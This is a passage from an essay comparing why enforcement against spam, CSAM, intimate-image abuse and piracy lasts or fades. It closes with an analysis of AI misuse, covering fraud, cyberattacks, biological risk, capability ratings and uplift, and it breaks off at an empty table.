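The FTC cared so much about authentication because reputation is of little use if a spammer can borrow someone else's. Under the industry's standards, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail these checks. Passing them doesn't prove that a sender is honest, since a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it. But that domain then gets its own bad reputation, and the spammer has to keep buying new ones.

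For years many senders didn't use the authentication standards. Google and Yahoo began requiring them in February 2024. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must now use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing email, and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail service in 2025. Google's rules are stricter than the federal law in some ways. Marketers must act on unsubscribe requests within two days instead of ten business days, and they can lose access to Gmail inboxes if too many people complain, even if every email was lawful.

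Spam is still close to half of all email. Coyne cites an estimate of 160 billion spam messages a day. To see how little of this reaches people, let s be the share of email that is spam and f the share of spam that filters stop. If filters never stop a legitimate message, then

spam's share of the inbox = s(1 − f) ÷ [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)]

In 2005 FTC staff tested two free mail services, whose filters stopped 86 and 95 percent of spam. If 48 percent of incoming mail is spam, those filters would leave inboxes that are about 11 and 4 percent spam. Google says that Gmail now stops more than 99.9 percent, which would leave inboxes where about one message in every thousand is spam.

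Estimates of the share of sent email that is spam are much less reliable than they look. Filtering companies usually measure the traffic that passes through their own systems, and they don't all count in the same way, so the FTC refused to compare figures from different companies. Spam's share can also fall because people send more legitimate email. It is also a poor measure of the load on networks. In one quarter of 2004, spam made up 80 percent of messages but only 21 percent of the data, because the average spam message was so small.

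### Why providers pay for it

Spam differs from the other harms mainly in that the person who receives it is the mail provider's own customer. The child in an abuse picture is rarely a customer of the company that hosts it, and a film studio isn't a customer of the pirate's internet provider. A mail provider that filters well keeps its users and reduces the load on its servers. As early as 2005, Consumer Reports was advising people to consider spam protection when choosing a provider.

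Filtering doesn't require cooperation from foreign police either. A provider can refuse a message without knowing who sent it. CAN-SPAM left providers free to set their own rules about what they accept, and Section 230 protects them when they block material in good faith.

Spam filtering also burdens businesses and legitimate senders. Businesses spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004, by one estimate, and filters block some legitimate email. Lyris, which made email marketing software, found that American providers wrongly filtered 3.3 percent of legitimate marketing email in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 percent in the second. Senders whose email is wrongly filtered have few ways to appeal. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022 for sending its fundraising emails to spam folders, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

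### One sale in 12 million emails

Why does anyone still send spam if filters stop nearly all of it? In 2008 researchers at CCIED, a joint centre of the University of California, San Diego and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, answered this by infiltrating a botnet called Storm, in a project they called Spamalytics.

Storm's operators sent their instructions through a layer of infected computers that relayed them to the machines sending the spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays and rewrote some of the links as the instructions passed through. People who clicked on a rewritten pharmacy link reached a harmless copy of the shop, which showed an error when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempted checkout as a sale. In another campaign, the spam told people to install software to view an electronic postcard. The real software would have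 infected their computers, so the researchers replaced it with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it.

| | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by receiving servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |
| Emails per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

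Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reported researchers' estimate that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam brought in about $7,000 a day, a decent income that leaves little room for extra costs. If the average order is $100 and the spammer earns the 40 percent commission typical of this trade, he makes $40 for every 12.4 million emails, or about $3.20 per million. He loses money if sending a million emails costs more than that. If filters let through half as many messages and sales fall in proportion, his break-even cost drops to $1.60 per million. So filters can make spam less profitable even while the amount of spam stays high, because the cheapest way to make up for lost sales is to send more.

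These figures come from one botnet over a few weeks, and some of the 28 people might not have completed their purchases. The gap between the columns is probably the more lasting result. Getting someone to run a malicious program took about a fiftieth as many emails as getting someone to buy pills. The FTC had already noticed spam shifting from advertising towards phishing and malware in 2005. In *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Levine (2026) describes spam, phishing and malware as "one big blended threat".

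### The banks behind the pills

Filters try to block spam at delivery. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, a group that included some of the Spamalytics researchers, looked for a weaker point after the customer clicks. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they collected nearly a billion spam-advertised web addresses over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software into 45 sales programmes. A programme runs the shops, takes the payments and ships the goods, while independent spammers do the advertising on commission.

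The researchers then tried to make 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, buying only herbal and over-the-counter products, replicas, and software they already had a licence to use. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 went through. Because the researchers worked with the company that issued the cards, they could see which bank handled the money for each seller, and they found only 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam in the three categories. This is a share of spam, not of sales, and it assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which repeat purchases almost always confirmed.

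Other parts of the business were concentrated too, with one Russian registrar selling almost 40 percent of the domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for about a dollar, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted such customers. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the sellers' banks for the relevant types of goods. They argued that a few test purchases could keep the list of these banks up to date faster than sellers could find new ones.

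Something close to this soon happened. Visa tightened its rules for high-risk sellers in 2011, and the owners of brands such as drugs and software began to make test purchases and complain. The card network would trace the seller's bank, which faced fines if it kept the account open. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programmes over about two years with 429 successful test orders, and compared them with records of roughly 170 complaints. When an account stopped appearing, they checked what happened to their next order from the same programme:

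| Next order after an account disappeared | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints were clearly associated with sellers changing banks, which was expensive. The old bank typically held back some of the seller's revenue as insurance against refunds, and a seller who left in a hurry could forfeit more than $1 million. The evidence that complaints drove sellers out of business is weaker. Pharmacies that had received a complaint were slightly less likely to stop taking orders than those that hadn't, and the difference for software is based on 16 accounts. The evidence that the software trade collapsed comes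 largely from what sellers told each other. One programme closed in November 2011 after losing its bank. A week after someone on a Russian-speaking forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, another post announced that all the programmes had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software company pursued every programme and each new account they opened. Two programmes kept their banks, apparently because they dropped that company's products and sold only counterfeits of other brands. The campaign against pharmacies was patchier, and the pharmacies were richer and had time to adapt. Some demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, although one advertiser complained that only about a tenth of his orders then went through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, hoping to leave the brand owners no grounds to complain.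 By 2012 around 70 percent of recent pharmacy payments carried a false label, such as "cosmetics" or "grocery stores", up from about 10 percent in 2010. The campaign still hurt, and one advertiser wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

Google (2015) later listed the disruption of these payments among its academic partners' successes. The method still suits illegal businesses that need many ordinary people to pay by card, and card companies have used similar pressure against sites that share AI models. It suits much of today's spam less well, because a phisher who steals a password never needs a merchant account, and a fraudster can ask victims for cryptocurrency or gift cards. The software sellers tried Bitcoin in 2012 and failed because few of their customers used it, but that is less of an obstacle now. The count of 13 banks dates from 2010 and may have changed.

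### Would a stronger law have worked?

Coyne argues that Americans came to see spam as ungovernable because Congress chose not to govern it. CAN-SPAM gave the FTC new duties without new funding, stopped recipients from suing, and ended state experiments that might have produced something better. The anti-spam movement then faded. *Alternative Visions of the Internet* (2026), a reply in Issues in Science and Technology by a writer who has published a history of spam, also attributes the outcome to a failure of vision and nerve rather than to accident.

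She is probably right that more money for enforcement would have helped. With 20 FTC cases in two years, the probability of punishment was negligible, and more investigators would have raised it. The argument for opt-in is weaker. The EU's ePrivacy Directive has generally required consent for marketing email to individuals since the early 2000s, and Europeans still need spam filters. Opt-in restrains companies that obey the law, but nearly all spam in 2004 already broke the weaker American law, and its senders would have ignored a stricter one too. AOL also saw spam from overseas rise by 10 percent after the Act passed, and a state law would have been even harder to enforce abroad.

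Filters may also explain why the movement faded, since people who see less spam have less reason to be angry. In *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, Coyne contrasts today's resignation with 1994, when two lawyers advertised their services on thousands of discussion forums and angry users sent so many complaints that they crashed the mail servers of the lawyers' internet provider. The law and the better filters arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

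Her case is strongest for lawful marketing. Large retailers obeyed CAN-SPAM, so they would probably have obeyed an opt-in rule too, and people would have had fewer newsletters to unsubscribe from. The rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 suggest that stricter standards were workable. Congress left such standards to private companies, which answer to their users and shareholders but not to voters.

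Robocalls, automated phone calls that play a recording, help test whether letting recipients sue spammers would have made a difference. A 1991 law lets Americans claim $500 for each illegal call, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose. The Do Not Call list kept law-abiding telemarketers away. But internet calling made calls almost free and caller numbers easy to fake, which gave robocallers the advantages that spammers already had. Between 2015 and early 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined robocallers about $208 million and collected $6,790.

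Phone companies could not copy the mail providers, because they had a legal duty to connect calls. The FCC allowed some blocking in 2017, and in 2019 it let companies block suspected illegal calls by default. Congress then required them to authenticate callers' numbers, and the large carriers had to comply by mid-2021. Americans still received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2024, although that includes lawful ones such as appointment reminders. Calls are also harder to filter than email, because a phone company has to decide whether to let a call through before anyone speaks.

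## Which conditions separate enforcement that lasts from enforcement that fades?

Americans can sue robocallers for $500 a call but still receive billions of robocalls. Email users see little spam even though they have no right to sue spammers. A strong right to sue is therefore not enough to make enforcement work, and it is not always needed.

All four regimes have also abandoned or rejected particular tools while continuing enforcement. Record labels stopped suing listeners, the FTC refused to build a do-not-email registry, and Facebook temporarily stopped scanning private messages in the EU. Any explanation has to cover why particular tools last as well as why whole regimes do. Most of the ideas here come from five scholars, none of whom was writing about online enforcement.

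### Who asks for enforcement, and who pays

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Everyone in the group gets the benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each would rather leave the paying to others. Let V be the benefit to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it and F one member's share of the benefit. That member gains by paying the whole cost alone if

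F × V > C

As an invented example, suppose blocking pirate streams costs £2 million a year and is worth £20 million in total to everyone who sells football. A league that gets a quarter of that benefit gains £5 million, so it will pay for the blocking even if nobody else contributes. Now suppose spam costs 100 million people $5 a year each, or $500 million in total. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, so even if CAN-SPAM let individuals sue, nobody would unless the law also set generous damages.

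Olson would therefore expect enforcement to last where a few victims lose a lot, and to fade where many lose a little. He admitted that his theory explains little about charities that campaign for other people. That is a large gap here, because NCMEC and the IWF act for children who can't organise. He also thought it irrational, in the economist's sense, to make sacrifices for an admittedly lost cause. Ending CSAM may be a lost cause, but hotline analysts work on getting particular files removed, which is achievable.

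The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at who pays as well as who gains. His typology, which The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) describes as widely used, has four types. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book that Wilson edited on the subject, gives the labels:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
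| Benefits spread over many | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

Enforcement should last longest under client politics, where the few who benefit watch closely and the many who bear the costs barely notice. Site blocking fits this pattern. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026), in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, observe that copyright owners are quick to call for blocks because other people bear the costs. Enforcement is harder to sustain under entrepreneurial politics, where somebody has to rouse a scattered public against a few firms, often after a scandal, and the firms keep defending their interests after the public loses interest. A strict opt-in rule for marketing email would have needed that kind of campaign for years.

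DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's good objection that often nobody knows beforehand how the costs and benefits will be distributed. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's cost to encrypted messaging apps depends on how a court eventually interprets "reasonable efforts."

### Making gatekeepers answer for others

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but might be able to prevent it. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are the standard example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four criteria and applies the framework to the internet:

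- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private reason to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties. The criteria concern whether a duty is justified, not whether it will last. But a duty that meets them works and places little burden on the gatekeeper, so there should be less pressure to drop it.

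Mail providers already had plenty of reasons of their own to filter spam, so filtering grew without any liability for letting it through. In Cox's case, both detection and reliability are weak, because an internet provider often can't tell which person in a household downloaded a song, and a customer it disconnects may be able to sign up elsewhere.

Kraakman also distinguished between kinds of gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, a bouncer turns people away by a simple test, and a chaperone supervises a client closely over time. Companies that match files against a hash list and report the hits to NCMEC act as whistleblowers and bouncers. A host that removes a film after a complaint is a bouncer. Minnesota's nudification law comes close to requiring a chaperone, since xAI would be liable for every picture that users got Grok to make, even those it didn't know about. Chaperoning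 costs more and leaves more room for dispute, so one would expect companies to fight it harder, as xAI did.

Some scholars doubt that lawmakers should rely on gatekeepers this much. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such liability is hard to justify over penalties for the wrongdoers and their firms, because the case for it rests on many conditions that are difficult to establish. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers*, on firms that regulators require to police other businesses, warns that a badly designed system gives those firms unaccountable authority. Both objections concern whether gatekeeper enforcement is good policy, but it can last for decades even if it is not.

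### Values that people won't price, and attention that wanders

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as too important to compare or trade. In one experiment, the researchers asked political activists about ordinary purchases and about exchanges that American law forbids. Putting a price on sacred values provoked moral outrage and made people want to reaffirm their own values.

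Their model also predicts that outraged people want to punish those who fail to punish offenders, as well as the offenders, and that they are angrier at a decision-maker who rejects the forbidden trade slowly than at one who rejects it quickly. A minister who asked for a cost-benefit analysis of policing CSAM would risk both reactions. So people rarely consider the claim that such policing is futile, whatever its merits.

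Zittrain makes a similar point about law. Regulators who can't enforce a rule against something like illegal parking may change the rule to fit the behaviour. With serious wrongs, he writes, pointing out the difficulty "simply asks regulators to be more insistent and creative". As a warning, he cites a 1997 US law that made it a crime to wilfully share copyrighted works online, even without seeking a profit. Without more money or priority for prosecutors, the law could not reduce infringement to its earlier level.

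Outrage also has limits. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with such a trade if someone presents it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as children's safety and private correspondence in the EU's argument over message scanning. That may be why the European Parliament could vote against extending the derogation in March 2026 without disgrace.

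The economist Anthony Downs thought that most public concern fades by itself. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of his 1972 essay. In his account, experts first worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them confident that somebody can fix it. They slowly learn what a fix would require, including what they would have to give up, and their interest declines. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

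Downs thought that problems go through this cycle if a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers much more than everyone else, if the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit many people, and if the problem is no longer exciting. NCII fits these conditions well. It affects an estimated one in eight American adults, or 12.5 percent, and millions of people enjoy platforms that let anyone post pictures within seconds.

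But Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes governments create during the excitement almost always outlive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still ran antipoverty programmes after the public had moved on. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, so institutions prolong policy efforts, but not indefinitely.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this using 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, including welfare and defence, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, shows no such rise. The federal government was growing throughout the period, which would raise later activity anyway, and reorganisations are an imperfect measure of effort.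 The finding still gives some support to Downs's view that attention falls after its peak, but not all the way to its starting level.

### Seven conditions

Between them, the theories and the four histories suggest seven conditions that help to keep enforcement going:

- Near-universal moral condemnation. Politicians can't safely say that the conduct is tolerable.
- An organised body that demands enforcement. Somebody with staff notices when enforcement slackens, and complains.
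- Costs that fall on firms able to carry them.
- A target that software or moderators can recognise reliably.
- A few controllable chokepoints.
- Value in each partial success. Removing one item helps someone, even if every other item stays up.
- A legal basis that survives challenge.

The ratings below are judgments about each regime as it stood in late 2026.

| Condition | CSAM | NCII | Piracy | Spam |
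|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Organised demand | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Costs on able firms | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Recognisable target | Strong for known files | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Few chokepoints | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Value in partial success | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Durable legal basis | Strong in the US, partial in the EU | Partial | Partial | Strong |
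| Has it lasted? | Yes | Too early to say | Yes, with different tools | Yes, mainly as private filtering |

Several of these ratings are open to dispute. One could score condemnation of piracy higher, because people respect copyright in the abstract. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 25,000 people in the EU in which 93 percent saw value in protecting it. But 48 percent of those aged 15 to 24, and 27 percent of those aged 55 to 64, thought it acceptable to get content illegally for personal use. Fewer than one in ten respondents thought enforcement benefited consumers like themselves. Politicians lose little by siding with people who hold these views.

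Spam control rates low on organised demand because this condition concerns pressure from outside the companies doing the enforcement. Google and Microsoft are highly organised, but they filter the spam themselves. When a provider's filters get worse, users leave, and no lobby holds the provider to account on their behalf.

CSAM gets only a partial rating on costs because scanning is cheap but creates expensive work for police and charities. NCII gets a weak rating on recognition, even with StopNCII's hashes, because a platform can match a picture only after the victim has found it and come forward.

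The most debatable rating is probably "strong" for spam's legal basis. CAN-SPAM itself has done little, but mail providers don't depend on it, and the law lets them refuse messages in good faith.

### When one condition changed

Comparing regimes is a weak test of which conditions make enforcement last, because regimes differ in many ways at once. Changes within a single regime are more useful, although other conditions always change somewhat too.

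The EU lost its legal basis for voluntary message scanning twice. Both times, condemnation of CSAM stayed strong, the same few companies held the chokepoint, and the hash lists kept growing. Reports about EU accounts fell sharply in the first gap, when Facebook stopped scanning, but tips to the German police barely dipped in the second, when its parent company kept scanning. A legal gap seems to interrupt enforcement only if the firms that scan treat it as a reason to stop. Legislators filled both gaps, the second after about four months, so strong condemnation and organised demand could restore the legal basis even though they hadn't protected it.

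When the RIAA stopped suing individual music sharers in December 2008, copyright law still favoured the record labels and the RIAA was as well organised as before. The problem was that suing users one at a time is expensive and unpopular, as Communications of the ACM notes. Each settlement also achieved very little, because the songs stayed available from millions of other people. Organised demand for enforcement and a sound legal basis were not enough to sustain it when there was no chokepoint and each success had little value. The labels were also losing revenue to piracy at the time, and a richer industry might have kept suing for longer.

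The Copyright Alert System provided the missing chokepoint, since five internet providers could reach a large share of American homes, but it ended after four years. It could warn people, but it didn't meet Kraakman's requirement of reliably stopping them.

SOPA's failure is evidence about whether new enforcement can begin, since existing copyright law survived untouched. Hollywood wanted site blocking both before and after January 2012, and the public had little sympathy for studios throughout. But until then copyright enforcement had looked like client politics, with burdens that few people noticed. The bills put visible burdens on Google, payment firms and internet providers, which could organise as well as the studios could, and millions of users learned from the blackout that the bills might burden them too.

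Britain offers a rough comparison. From 2011, copyright owners there got judges to order website blocks case by case, so the public had no single vote to rally against. The two legal systems differ too much for the comparison to prove anything, but weak public support seems to be a bigger obstacle to creating new powers than to using existing ones.

The 48-hour removal duty has barely started, so the most useful evidence predates it. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment on X, only the copyright complaints got pictures removed, and the most important difference between the complaints was X's legal exposure. This is the closest any of the seven conditions has come to a controlled test, and it suggests that a legal duty matters a great deal when a company has little reason of its own to act.

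Since May 2026 both kinds of complaint have had legal force. If the researchers repeated the experiment and found that the gap had closed, that would be good evidence that the duty had an effect. Repeating it again in 2030 would provide even better evidence, because it would show what platforms do after the announcements stop. Downs's argument is a reason for concern, because Congress gave the job to an existing agency without a dedicated budget instead of creating an organisation whose survival depends on doing it.

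Courts can also end such a duty, as happened in France. The Loi Avia gave platforms 24 hours to remove many kinds of obviously illegal content, which would have forced them to make hasty judgments about speech, and the Constitutional Council struck the deadline down. Intimate pictures are a narrower category and easier to recognise, which should help the American law in court, though it is still hard to tell whether the person pictured consented.

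### How much four cases can settle

Enforcement can last without broad condemnation, as piracy enforcement has for more than 25 years. It can also last without an organised outside body demanding it, as spam filtering has.

None of the regimes that have lasted is a clear counterexample to the other five conditions. Bearable costs and chokepoints have the stronger case for being necessary, because several tools that faded lacked them. The labels' lawsuits lacked a chokepoint and cost too much for what they achieved. The FTC's spam cases chased senders one at a time on a budget that Congress hadn't increased. Communications of the ACM cites similar evidence from research on other online crimes. Closing the drug market Silk Road had little effect on the growth of online drug trafficking, and closing Backpage, a site for commercial sex advertisements, caused no observable fall in visitors to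 such sites. Both were large targets, but their users could go elsewhere.

Some conditions seem able to replace one another. Profit gives publishers a reason to report the same material every day, as moral horror does for hotlines. Private incentives can also replace legal compulsion, as they do for mail providers. When material is hard to recognize, a complainant can identify it, as victims do through StopNCII. Persistence can make up for an imperfect chokepoint, as it did in one software company's campaign against spammers' banks.

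The evidence can't separate the effects of the remaining conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and four regimes can cover at most four of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. The big platforms are both the chokepoint and the firms able to pay, so we can learn little from these regimes about what a chokepoint run by a poor organisation would achieve. Condemnation of CSAM helped to create the legal basis for enforcement, because the Supreme Court allowed states to ban possession partly to shrink a market in child abuse. The four regimes also aren't independent of each other, since StopNCII borrowed hash matching from the fight against CSAM, and victims borrowed copyright forms from the film studios.

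These four harms are also a biased sample, because they are familiar as a result of people still fighting them. A proper test would include abandoned enforcement campaigns that hardly anyone remembers, and those are hard to collect. According to DeLong, Wilson wrote that a single explanation of regulatory politics is about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. Seven conditions are more useful than one, but they work best as a list of places to look for weakness, not as ratings to add up into a score.

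### Does lasting mean worth having?

Enforcement may last for all these reasons without having any merit. According to the political scientist Matthew Cahn, Murray Edelman, a theorist of symbolic politics, thought that effective elites arouse anxiety in order to quell it. A law against a hated crime does that with little effort. Tetlock and colleagues raise the related possibility that people who have expressed their outrage feel no need to do more. Institutions also have their own reasons to continue. A charity needs donors, and an enforcement contractor is paid to find more pirated links.

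Symbolism explains part of the record. It best explains measures that require little spending, such as harsh criminal laws that short-staffed prosecutors seldom use. State laws against posting intimate pictures looked much like this for years. Symbolism explains daily spending less well. Mail providers run filters that most customers never think about, publishers pay for billions of notices that earn them no public praise, and NCMEC's analysts keep adding to a hash list that the public never sees.

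Self-interest is harder to rule out, because an agency that protects itself and an agency that does useful work may behave alike. Some decisions count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which organisations always want more to do. The FTC advised Congress against a registry that would have enlarged its role. NCMEC let companies bundle reports, which lowered its best-known statistic, and announced that it had found nothing actionable in Amazon's reports. The RIAA gave up its lawsuits. Wilson's explanation still relies on self-interest. In a passage that DeLong quotes, he was struck by agencies' "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts". The FTC would have looked ridiculous running a directory for spammers. But an agency that fears scandal will drop tools that fail visibly and embarrassingly, so even this motive removes some bad enforcement.

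Some of these conditions are better signs than others that enforcement is worthwhile. Organised demand and moral condemnation can sustain a useless system as easily as a useful one. So can burdens that fall on other people, which is largely why Italy's Piracy Shield and the Spanish match-day blocks have survived serious errors. Enforcement is more likely to be worthwhile when each partial success has value, because somebody benefits, and when the target is recognisable, because that keeps mistakes down.

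Sustained enforcement is better evidence of value when the party that keeps it going also pays for it. A publisher that buys takedown notices year after year presumably finds them worth the money, whereas a league that pays nothing for blocks would want them even if they barely worked. Marcus and colleagues recommend that copyright owners contribute to the cost of the blocks they request, as Issa's bill would require. If leagues kept requesting as many blocks under such a rule, that would be much better evidence that the blocks are worth having.

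The test doesn't work for CSAM, where the people who benefit most are children who pay nothing and can't ask for anything. The case for enforcement there rests on direct evidence from police and analysts of children found and images that no longer circulate.

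## How far does AI misuse resemble these harms?

"AI misuse" ranges from a fake nude of a classmate to help with a biological weapon. Some of it already falls under the regimes for CSAM and NCII. A sexual image of a child or of an unwilling adult is usually illegal to share whether or not a model made it, and police can look for the file, the person who posted it and the tool that produced it. Other kinds of misuse fit these regimes less well and differ a good deal from one another.

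| Kind of misuse | What enforcement could act on | Who would complain | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | The file, the person who posts it, the tool | The person pictured, or a hotline | Daily |
| Fraud and spam | The deception, the sender's accounts | People who lose money | Daily |
| Cyberattacks | The break-in, the attacker's AI account, sometimes a file | The organisation attacked | Daily |
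| Biological or chemical weapons | Preparations, the user's AI account | Nobody until an attack | Very rarely |
| A dangerous capability | The model | Nobody | It exists before any misuse |

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

Among AI misuses, fraud most resembles spam. Criminals increasingly use deepfakes for scams, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment by international experts. A language model can also write a different message to every victim, which makes comparing messages less useful for filtering. But sender authentication and reputation scores should keep working because they don't depend on the wording.

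Cyberattacks are acts too, and breaking into a computer without permission is a crime whatever tool the attacker uses. Malware is a file, and security firms share its fingerprints much as NCMEC shares hashes. But an attacker can use a capable model to rewrite the malware so that its fingerprint no longer matches, which makes the AI account a more useful target for enforcement than the file. With biological weapons, enforcement has to begin while someone is still preparing, because waiting for the harm is unacceptable.

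In the last row, enforcement targets the model itself. OpenAI rates its models for cyber risk and calls a model "Critical" if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a goal. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and rated its successor, GPT-6 Astra, Critical. OpenAI then tightened security around Astra, including isolating the model more strictly and monitoring everything it does. These rules apply whether or not anyone has misused the model.

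Piracy law has no equivalent to rules about AI capability, because it generally allows tools with lawful uses, such as the video recorder. A model that finds security flaws also has lawful uses, since it is just as useful to the people who fix them. A rule about capability therefore has to restrict something that mostly does good in order to prevent the harm it might do.

### The same request from two people

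Someone who asks a model to look for weaknesses in a company's login page may work for the company or may be planning to attack it. The two requests can be identical, so even better software couldn't tell them apart from the text alone. With an intimate picture, the missing fact is whether the person in it consented, and that person can say. The missing fact in an AI request is usually the user's intention, which a user with bad intentions will lie about.

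This makes mistakes harmful in both directions. Inside Privacy, summarising the same international report, notes that restricting harmful cyber uses can be difficult without slowing down defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do. Biology has the same problem. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could also have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Anthropic blocked the use voluntarily, and Gounder, a physician, points out that the law provides no safeguards of its own.

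Hash matching doesn't help much against AI misuse because there is usually no earlier copy of a harmful request to match. Most of the text in such a request may also appear in ordinary textbooks, and a laboratory procedure, unlike a picture of a child's abuse, isn't contraband in itself.

AI misuse also lacks the kind of motivated complainant who gets websites taken down quickly. Fraud victims complain after losing money, and companies complain after noticing a break-in, but people who will catch a disease that somebody releases in three years can't complain today.

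### When one success is enough

Hotline analysts can point to the files they removed this week, but people who try to prevent a biological attack have much less evidence of their results. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year and good enforcement cuts it to half a percent, the probability of ten years without an attack is about 90 percent without the enforcement (0.99¹⁰) and about 95 percent with it (0.995¹⁰). A decade without an attack is likely either way, so it is very weak evidence that the enforcement worked.

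Its value has to come from a calculation instead. Let n be the number of people who try and p the probability that each one succeeds (not Becker's p, which was the probability of punishment). One person fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose that enforcement is leaky and stops nine out of ten people who would have tried:

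| Each attempt's chance of success | 1,000 people try | 100 people try |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001 | 63% | 10% |
| p = 0.1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the right-hand column, a hundred people still get through. That is a large improvement if the task is hard, because most of them will fail anyway. If the task is easy, stopping the other 900 achieves almost nothing by this measure, and even ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

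So the futility claim can be right for an easy task, but only when the first success does most of the damage, as it might with a contagious disease. In the easy case, enforcement cuts the expected number of successes, n × p, from 100 to 10. If each success is a ransomware attack on a different hospital, enforcement prevents 90 attacks on average. The value of leaky enforcement therefore depends on whether each success adds to the harm, as with spam and CSAM, or the first one causes nearly all of it.

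The formula assumes that everyone who tries has the same chance of success, and that enforcement stops a typical sample of them. In practice, enforcement probably stops the least capable first. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people each have a 0.0001 chance of success, and the other ten, who are trained, each have a 0.05 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 46 percent. If enforcement removes 900 of the untrained people and none of the trained ones, that chance falls only to about 41 percent.

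It also assumes that attempts are independent, which can be badly wrong. There might be a 1 percent chance that a method works, giving everyone a success rate of 0.1, and a 99 percent chance that it doesn't work at all. The average p would still be 0.001, but the chance of at least one success would be about 1 percent whether 1,000 people tried or 100. The overall risk would therefore be much smaller than if attempts were independent, and stopping nine-tenths of them would hardly change it. Attempts that depend on the same model or the same published trick could be linked in this way.

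AI can raise both the number of people who try and p, each person's chance of success. More people may try if the task looks manageable, and each may do better with AI's help. Researchers call the second effect uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools and sources available. When p is small, the chance of at least one success rises nearly in proportion to it. If 100 people try and AI doubles p from 0.001 to 0.002, that chance rises from 10 to 18 percent.

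### Uplift in biology

Tests of uplift usually give one group an AI model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare their work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collect the results, including these:

| Models | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
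|---|---|---|---|
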